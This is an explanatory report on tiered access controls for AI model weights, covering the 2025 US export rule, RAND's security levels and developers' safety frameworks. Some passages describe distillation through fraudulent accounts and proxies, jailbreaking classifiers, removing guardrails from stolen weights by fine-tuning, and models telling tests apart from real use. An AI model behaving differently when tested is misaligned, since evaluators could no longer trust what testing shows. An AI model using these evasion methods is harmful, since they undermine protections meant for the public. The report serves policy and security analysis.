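# Access controls on AI model weights, tiered by national security risk

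## What is ranked, who is kept out, and what would count as proof

Access controls on AI models are rules about who may hold or use a model. Governments impose some of them, mostly through export law, and the companies that build the models impose others. Several recent controls are tiered. The more harm a model could do in an adversary's hands, such as helping to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, the fewer people may have it and the stricter the terms. The US government wrote a rule of this kind for model weights in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began restricting its strongest models in April 2026.

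### The file and the service

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer starts with an architecture, a design for a long series of mathematical operations, whose output is meaningless at first. Training runs large quantities of data through these operations and repeatedly adjusts the weights, which determine how much each operation counts, until the output becomes useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a US rule issued in January 2025, singles out the weights partly because architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

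The weights are also easier to control than know-how about training, because they are a single file that can be kept in a known, secure place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes this know-how as scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation.

Most people who use a strong model never handle its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call on another), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. A model available only in this way is closed-weight, while one whose weights anyone may download is open-weight. Bengio and colleagues list seven gradations of access, including one in which customers adapt a model to their needs through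 the API without holding the weights.

When people use a model on the developer's own machines, the developer can monitor their requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, said in its 2024 report on open-weight models that the developer cannot withdraw access, moderate use or see what users do. Download sites can take a model down, but people who already have it can share it in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

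A stolen copy of a closed-weight model is no easier to get back. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on protecting weights, explains that monitoring of the API stops mattering once a thief runs the model independently. Guardrails trained into the weights don't help much either, because the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training. (The thief does still need hardware. NTIA notes that large models are likelier to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have some purchase. That is little comfort if the thief is a state with data centres of its own.)

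Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, where separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests. A weaker model answers those that touch on hacking, on biology and chemistry, or on copying the model's abilities. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5, for which Anthropic lifts the hacking screen. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both for 30 days to look for misuse. These safeguards are all part of the service, so someone who copied the weights would get the model without them.

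Even when a developer keeps a model's weights closed and offers it only as a service, users find prompts that get past the safeguards. But the developer can see that happen and respond.

### Three things a tier can rank

A tiered system can rank models, recipients, or the security around the weights. The US rule of January 2025 used all three. Officials were to weigh each licence application by the destination's sensitivity, the computing power or model performance involved, and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

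The model itself is commonly ranked by training compute or tested capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, so two models with the same training compute may differ a good deal in what they can do. Tested capability is more closely tied to the harm that governments worry about, but it is only as good as the test. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

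Recipients can be sorted by country, nationality or organisation, and these criteria can classify the same person differently. A French engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco is domestic by location and employer but foreign by nationality. Restrictions can also depend on ownership. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in other countries. Recipients can also be sorted by purpose. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, separates access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and for cyberdefenders looking for holes in their own systems. An organisation might have a good claim to access under one of these headings and none under the others.

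Security levels rank how hard the weights are to steal from wherever they are kept. The best-known scale, RAND's, runs from SL1 to SL5 according to how capable an attacker the protection can withstand.

Suppose a government tests models for hacking ability and calls those above a certain score "high". A developer has one high model, Heron, and a weaker one, Wren. Two foreign customers want to run Heron in their own data centres: a telephone company in an allied country, and a bank in a country that officials trust less. Both data centres meet a strict security standard. The telephone company gets a copy of Heron's weights, while the bank may use Heron only through the developer's service. If the telephone company then moves the weights to an ordinary rented server, it loses its permission. Both customers may hold Wren on any server they like. Permission therefore depends on the model, who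 holds it and where it is kept, and somebody has to keep checking all three.

The government in the example could also have let the bank hold Heron under still tighter security. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned similar security conditions in 2025 for storing the most advanced models in places with a higher risk of diversion. Whether tighter security makes up for a riskier country depends on who is likely to try to steal the model, because measures that stop criminals may not stop the local intelligence service.

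### The terms of export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, "in any manner", so sending a file abroad over the internet qualifies. Under US export controls, a licence requirement means that the exporter needs the government's permission beforehand, and officials can refuse it.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is in the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people whom the law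 classes as "protected individuals". Roughly everyone else is a foreign national for this purpose. The regulations use the term "foreign person", which also includes companies incorporated abroad.

Much depends on what counts as a "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, says that giving an employee the weights probably is one, but answering someone's prompts through a service probably is not, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay relies partly on the Bureau's own 2016 position that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government could argue that a service still hands over the technology gradually, because a rival who collects enough answers from a strong model can train a weaker one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The 2025 rule avoided the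 problem by placing no new restrictions on apps and APIs, but the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic in June 2026 raised it directly.

### The claim that every tier depends on

Whatever a tier ranks, and whoever sets it, it has worked only if a certain sentence is true: nobody outside the permitted group has had access. That is a hard sentence to prove. It is a negative, it covers every copy and every user over the whole period, and a single exception makes it false. It also runs together four separate claims:

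1. Nobody copied the weights out.
2. No unauthorised insider used them.
3. Every outside user was who they said they were.
4. No permitted user passed access on.

Theft of model weights is hard to rule out because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. This would still be true if a thief had escaped notice or if a company had found a theft and kept quiet. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They are also the attackers best able to leave no trace, so the lack of known cases is weakest as evidence about the thefts governments worry about most.

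An employee with the right permissions could run the model on the company's own machines with the classifiers switched off. A system that watches only for large files leaving the network would not detect this, because the weights never leave. Who counts as unauthorised also depends on the tier. Under a rule that sorts people by nationality, an engineer may have every password the job requires and still be unauthorised.

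Controls on outside users have failed in at least one documented case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were trying to distill the model, which did not require access to its weights. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods. It detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company uses it to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. The report still seems credible on the narrow point that people got past Anthropic's restrictions, because a company gains little by inventing evidence of that.

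In the same episode, the Chinese developers got access through commercial proxy services, which resell the use of Claude and other models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Customers can also pass access on to others without bad intent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in June 2026 that companies build models into internal tools and into agents that send requests automatically. A foreign employee or contractor might then use a restricted model without ever logging in to it. To the developer, this looks like normal use by an honest customer. Any records of who used the tool are with the customer.

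Evidence for one of the four claims does little to support the other three. A developer could guard the weights file perfectly and still serve thousands of impostors. The failures also differ in how long they last. A developer can end an impostor's access by closing the false account, though it can't take back the answers already collected. It can't revoke access to a weights file that someone has copied.

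It is reasonable to ask for evidence that would have looked different if a security claim were false, but not for certainty. A company's statement that it knows of no theft fails this test unless the company had a way to detect one. If the company could have edited the record before anyone else saw it, outsiders have to trust the company as well as the record.

### Four questions for each case

The cases differ greatly in legal form, so it helps to ask the same questions of each. What did the government or company rank, and by what measure? Whom did it admit? What evidence showed that the limit held?

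In a commentary, RUSI asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those who are excluded. It contrasts the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under a published law, with a US executive order of June 2026 that relies on a classified threshold. Secrecy may be justified, because a published threshold could show an adversary which abilities matter most, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether officials put a given model in the right tier.

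For the June 2026 launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, Anthropic ranked the model's capabilities, chiefly in hacking and biology, using its own tests and some by outside partners. It gave the general public access to Fable 5, the screened version, and selected organisations access to Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking screen. Its evidence came from attempts to defeat the screens. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards generally, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. These results are useful for judging what a person can get out of Fable 5 after logging in, but not whether anyone outside the selected organisations had used Mythos 5 or whether the weights had stayed where Anthropic put them.

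## The US export rule of January 2025: a threshold set by training compute

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was mainly a rule about chips, but it also added a new entry, 4E091, to the US list of controlled goods and technology. Under this entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models from the United States to any other country, to send them on from there to a third, or to transfer them within any foreign country. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply.

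### Counting operations

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. The Bureau defined parameters as any values learned in training, so the term means the same as weights. The operation count included the main training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data.

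The Bureau set out the arithmetic in a technical note, using a single layer of a neural network with N weights. To process one item of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N. It then works backwards through the layer to find out how each weight should change, which costs another 4N. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations. In a language model the items are tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts a text, and the same formula is the usual estimate for the whole model:

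training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters and 2×10^13 training tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations, which is above the line. A model with 4×10^11 parameters and 1.5×10^13 tokens comes to 3.6×10^25, about a third of the threshold. Its developer could train it on nearly three times as much text before the weights needed a licence. (Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, N is the number in use, because the rule counted arithmetic and not the size of the file.)

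The Bureau anticipated that a developer might try to keep the count low by having a large model write the training data for a small one. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model.

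Suppose the smaller model above took 15% of its training tokens from the larger one. Its own training counts for 3.6×10^25 operations, and the larger model's training adds 1.2×10^26. Generating the 2.25 trillion tokens, at 2N operations each, adds about 4.5×10^24. The total is roughly 1.6×10^26, so the smaller model's weights need a licence. If it had taken 9% of its tokens from the larger model, the count would have stayed at 3.6×10^25.

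### The exclusions for open models and their closed rivals

Entry 4E091 did not control open-weight models, whose parameters had been "published" as the export regulations define that word. The Bureau judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Developers could also build on an open model without bringing the result under control, as long as the additional training did not exceed 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the number of operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The Bureau's explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2×10^25, but the 2.5×10^25 in the control text is probably what the Bureau meant, because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

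A second exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best open one. 4E091 did not control a model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, as measured by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks." The calculation had to be based on the most efficient published training methods. The Bureau reasoned that no one would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

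In practice, the threshold was 10^26 training operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 3×10^26 operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2×10^26 to any country without a licence under 4E091. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau also specified that the number should not decrease as training methods improved, so the threshold could only rise. The exclusion did not require the open model to be American, so a Chinese company that published a strong enough model would have loosened the US controls on its American competitors.

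When the Bureau wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this exclusion did not yet exempt any known model.

### Whether compute measures harm

The Bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of data and compute. It also pointed to a general consensus that, for a given architecture, more compute is associated with better performance.

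The practical case for a compute threshold is probably stronger than the scientific one. A developer knows months ahead whether the finished weights will need a licence, and nobody has to agree on a test of what the model can do. Outsiders can also partly observe compute. The Bureau had in mind training runs on thousands of advanced chips over several months, and a company that rents out those chips knows roughly how much computation they can do, though it can't tell from its rental records whether the model is good at writing malware.

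The Bureau's two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 concerned feasibility and expected risk more than measured harm. First, companies already stored models below that level all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so officials thought control could work only above it. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

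The most obvious problem is that training can become more efficient. If a better method matches the performance of the 1.2×10^26 model with a third of the arithmetic, the new model uses only 4×10^25 operations and its weights need no licence, although it can do the same damage. The rule had a mechanism for raising the threshold when open models improved, but none for lowering it when training needed less computation. The Bureau itself wrote that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because proprietary advances let their developers get more capability from the same computational resources.

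The rule did count later training, but only by the number of operations it took, not by what the model learned. Fine-tuning that used 1% as many operations as the original run would raise the smaller model's total from 3.6×10^25 to 3.64×10^25, even if it made a general assistant skilled at hacking.

The rule did not count the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it writes 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much computation, but its classification stays the same. This omission matters more for weights than for a service, because whoever holds the weights can run the model for as long as their hardware allows.

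To illustrate the danger, the Bureau described a specialised model, trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, that helps non-experts make weapons. Such a model could be dangerous even if it were trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations, but Entry 4E091 set no lower threshold for it.

Training compute seems a defensible first filter for general-purpose models of the same generation that were trained in similar ways. It is a weak measure of harm, and a fixed threshold becomes a weaker one each year. The Bureau said it would consider better measures as they became available. The rule still required some capability testing, because someone would have needed benchmarks to decide which open model was the most advanced.

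### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Everywhere else was in the middle group. According to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, the rule allowed unlimited chip exports to the allies, limited numbers to the middle group and none to the bottom group.

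Weights worked differently, because the Bureau looked separately at where a company had its headquarters and where it would keep the file.

| Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent | Weights kept in an allied country | Weights kept in a middle-group country | Weights kept in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States or an ally | No licence needed if the facility meets the security conditions | No licence needed if the facility meets the security conditions | Licence needed |
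| Anywhere else | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The top row depended on a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the only exception open to 4E091 weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive's copy of the regulations, has the full conditions. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. One passage in the Bureau's preamble applies this presumption to every application for weights, but the regulation itself limits it to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the top group.

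The rule treated weights much more harshly than chips. A middle-group country could import chips up to a set total of processing power between 2025 and 2027, with a presumption of approval until it reached the limit. There was no such allowance for weights. The Bureau reasoned that a single diversion could permanently give a terrorist organisation the full abilities of a model, and that further copies would be hard to stop. In the earlier example, the allied telephone company could have had its copy of Heron, but the bank would have faced a presumption of denial however well it guarded the file.

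The Bureau's treatment of staff depended mainly on their employer rather than their nationality. It exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the top group of countries from the new licence requirement for deemed exports. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco developer would therefore not have needed a licence under this requirement to work with the weights.

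The rule also covered some models made by non-American companies. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau applied it to weights by treating a data centre as a plant, its advanced chips as major components and the weights as the product. If the chips were subject to US export regulations, so were the weights. A French company that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations in France on such chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, with a presumption of denial. It could have sent them to its own secure data centre in Brazil under the exception. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other hardware would not have removed the controls.

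### The security conditions abroad

A company using the exception had to keep the weights in a facility that met requirements for baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel checks. The Bureau set a later date, 15 January 2026, for these requirements.

The rule took as its baseline FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and added some requirements. The operator had to install hardware and software to detect tampering, and keep windows out of the core server areas. It also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. Each year an accredited outside assessor had to certify that the facility complied, and the operator had to make the certificate available to the Bureau.

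The cybersecurity requirements dealt with theft of the weights more directly. Operators had to log use of the model and store the weights on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and limit its output rate to what its legitimate purpose required. If an interface was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, secured against attempts to extract the model.

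The six-month test is strict because even a slow connection can copy a large model in that time. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which a connection sending about 127 kilobytes a second can copy in six months. An ordinary office internet line is much faster. The cap would not stop a patient thief, but it would make the theft take months, which gives the operator time to notice.

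The operator had to run a programme against insider threats and vet anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a country under an arms embargo, and run further checks on people who had worked for a company from one of those places.

The outside assessor came closest of anything in the rule to supplying independent evidence. An assessor can find that a rate limit is missing or that the logs are incomplete. But a certificate is still evidence about the safeguards, and a facility could pass in March and have its weights stolen in June. The conditions also applied only to companies that wanted to use the exception. A developer that kept its weights only in Virginia exported nothing, so it didn't need the exception and didn't have to meet its security requirements. For most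 leading American developers, the domestic copy of the weights would have been the one most worth stealing.

### What an exporter had to know

Before sending weights abroad, a company had to count the operations used to train its model, including any used to generate training data, and check whether an exclusion applied. For the exclusion based on the best open model, it could classify its model itself, relying on guidance from the Bureau or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the Bureau for a ruling. It then had to find out where the recipient and its ultimate parent were headquartered, and whether the facility met the security conditions.

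A company importing chips under the same exception had to sign a certificate with several promises, including one not to rent the chips to customers from outside the top group for training 4E091 models. Oddly, the Bureau asked for no such certificate from a company receiving weights. The exporter of the weights had to ensure that the recipient had the required security in place, and the yearly assessment was the main document it could rely on.

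The rule also added a warning for cloud providers to the Bureau's list of "red flags", which are signs that a sale may end in an illegal export. Red flag 28 applied to any company providing computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the top group. The Bureau's main example is a foreign company's American subsidiary that rents a cluster of chips inside the United States. When training ends, the cloud provider hands over the weights, and the subsidiary can quickly send them to its parent.

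The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights were exported without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. According to an article in the National Law Review, these requirements effectively restricted renting computing power to Chinese AI developers, which earlier rules had left possible. The restriction depended heavily on the customer's honesty. A provider can estimate how much computation its own chips have done, but if a customer splits a training run between two providers, the run may look small to both.

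### A rescission that took 18 months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists three guidance documents issued at the same time, on chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and China's own advanced chips. None dealt with sending finished weights abroad. Commerce promised a replacement rule but did not say whether it would control weights. The National Law Review article concluded that the rescission appeared to have reopened the gap for cloud services.

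A year after the announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. One version of the press release had said that Commerce "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process. Five days after GAO's document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the part of the regulations on licence applications, still contained the procedure for asking whether a model fell outside 4E091.

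The law firm Pillsbury advised companies with covered weights to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A company could argue that it had relied on the press release, but a later administration might not agree. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance on the limits of the pause. The guidance confirmed, according to Greenberg Traurig, that an older licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force, but it did not settle the status of weights.

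Commerce had meanwhile drafted a replacement, which it sent to other agencies in February 2026 but withdrew on 13 March. The regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), described a plan to rescind "portions" of what the diffusion rule had added, without specifying which.

A new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This requirement overlaps with red flag 28, but it applies to the chips and covers far fewer countries. The Bureau also restored the earlier licence requirements for chips.

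The Bureau has formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). If the repeal covers everything the rule added, it also removed 4E091 and the 10^26 threshold for exporting weights. But the earlier plan was to rescind only "portions" of the rule, so a company with weights to export should check the current control list before assuming the threshold is gone.

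## RAND's security levels and the developers that adopted them

The diffusion rule attached security conditions only to weights that a company wanted to send abroad. Developers choose their own security for weights they keep at home. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their security partly with the SL1 to SL5 scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND.

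### From hobbyists to intelligence agencies

RAND's researchers sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time, money and prior access involved. Each security level should stop the class with the same number and includes all the measures from the levels below. The table uses the class definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their 2026 study.

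| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Controls on who can reach the weights, an access log, multifactor login |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the company's network, outside security reviews |
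| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Central storage, few authorised readers, software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights while in use |
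| SL5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

The security levels are not evenly spaced. An SL5 attacker can spend a hundred times as much as an SL4 attacker. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but it limits the SL5 class to the few operations that the most capable states consider their highest priorities.

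SL3 covers both a criminal group of about ten professionals and an insider, such as a senior researcher, who has less money and hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

To decide which measures belonged in each security level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in categories such as compromised credentials, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for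 OC3, the defence would start at SL3. RAND adjusted the lists of measures in further rounds of consultation.

The lists are therefore expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but agreed less as the attackers got stronger. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop even the strongest attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

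RAND made these estimates in 2024, and AI has since changed what a small team can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. RAND's class definitions still apply, because an operation counts as OC3 if it is roughly as capable as ten professionals working for several months, however many people take part. But SL2 may no longer be enough to stop one person with $10,000. A stolen model of this kind, without its safeguards, could also help the thief steal the next model.

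### The abilities that trigger stronger security

Developers use safety frameworks to tie the security of a model's weights to how dangerous the model is. Each developer names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger protection for the weights of any model that has one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 developers. The developers write their own frameworks and can amend them.

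The first trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives such a model its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The numbers on Anthropic's scale do not correspond to RAND's. Later triggers include a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, and one that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff.

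At OpenAI, hacking ability alone can put a model in the "Critical" category. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a model meets the threshold if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025. They apply to what it calls critical capability levels and are meant to show where theft would matter most.

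None of the four triggers in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking. Earlier versions listed it as an ability to assess, but the February 2026 version dropped the reference without explanation, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic limits who may use Claude Mythos 5 without its screen largely because of the model's hacking ability, but its policy does not require stronger protection of the weights for that reason. The weights probably get ASL-3 protection anyway, because Anthropic applies it to its most powerful models for their biological and chemical abilities. Hacking ability therefore triggers a security requirement at the other company but not at Anthropic.

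### The attackers that developers promise to stop

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it hopes ASL-3 will keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

The largest exclusion concerns insiders. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. It then widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders who don't work for a state, and state-compromised insiders who are not especially sophisticated. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the standard, the same month.

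RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3, and how far short depends on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated. The exclusion limits only what Anthropic promises, and the company does have defences against its own staff. Its October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 measures includes temporary instead of standing access to weights, approval by more than one person, and fake weights files that reveal an intruder, all of which would hinder a dishonest employee.

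Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its security standard for misuse risks to what it calls Security Level 2+ in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes this level as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The label is confusing because those are roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3, which SL3 is meant to stop. SL2+ is either SL3 under a lower label or a standard aimed at the same attackers without all of SL3's measures.

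For OpenAI's Astra, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It is unclear from this list whether the measures would stop a criminal group, a bribed engineer or an intelligence service. Some of them, such as isolated test environments, may be meant as much to contain the model as to prevent theft. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's containment work to the risks of developing and testing such models internally.

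### A commitment that became a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to stronger security for more dangerous models, at a standard that Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4. The new version mentions SL4 only in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace scarce weapons specialists, Anthropic recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In its own plan for such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

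In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It quoted RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible". The quotation is accurate, but RAND applied the phrase only to SL5, and Anthropic moved the SL4 standard.

The competitive argument seems better. If Anthropic stopped to build SL4 defences while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace. Anthropic still promises that if it had a clear lead in models that can automate research, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development as needed until it had one.

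Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, partly because they think it is better for a company to admit constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had. Williams and Freund's main worry about other companies was that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but Google DeepMind raised its security standard less than two months later.

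### What current security can stop

In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for any company that sells access to a model, because the machines that answer customers need some connection to the outside world.

Some of the missing measures take years to build. RAND's higher levels require companies to rethink how they build data centres. They also call for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. In mid-2024, RAND considered this technology promising but not ready for production. For SL5, RAND wants a device that does not yet exist, similar to the hardware modules that banks use to hold encryption keys but able to run a model without releasing its weights. RAND advises companies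 that may need a high level soon to start on the slowest measures before they have finished the easier ones.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old targets, says that in February 2026 the company proposed a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to work on more immediate improvements, and wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and begun putting some of the controls into production, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical protection, but judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. The February list of candidate projects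 also included a study of confidential computing, which was not one of the two that Anthropic chose.

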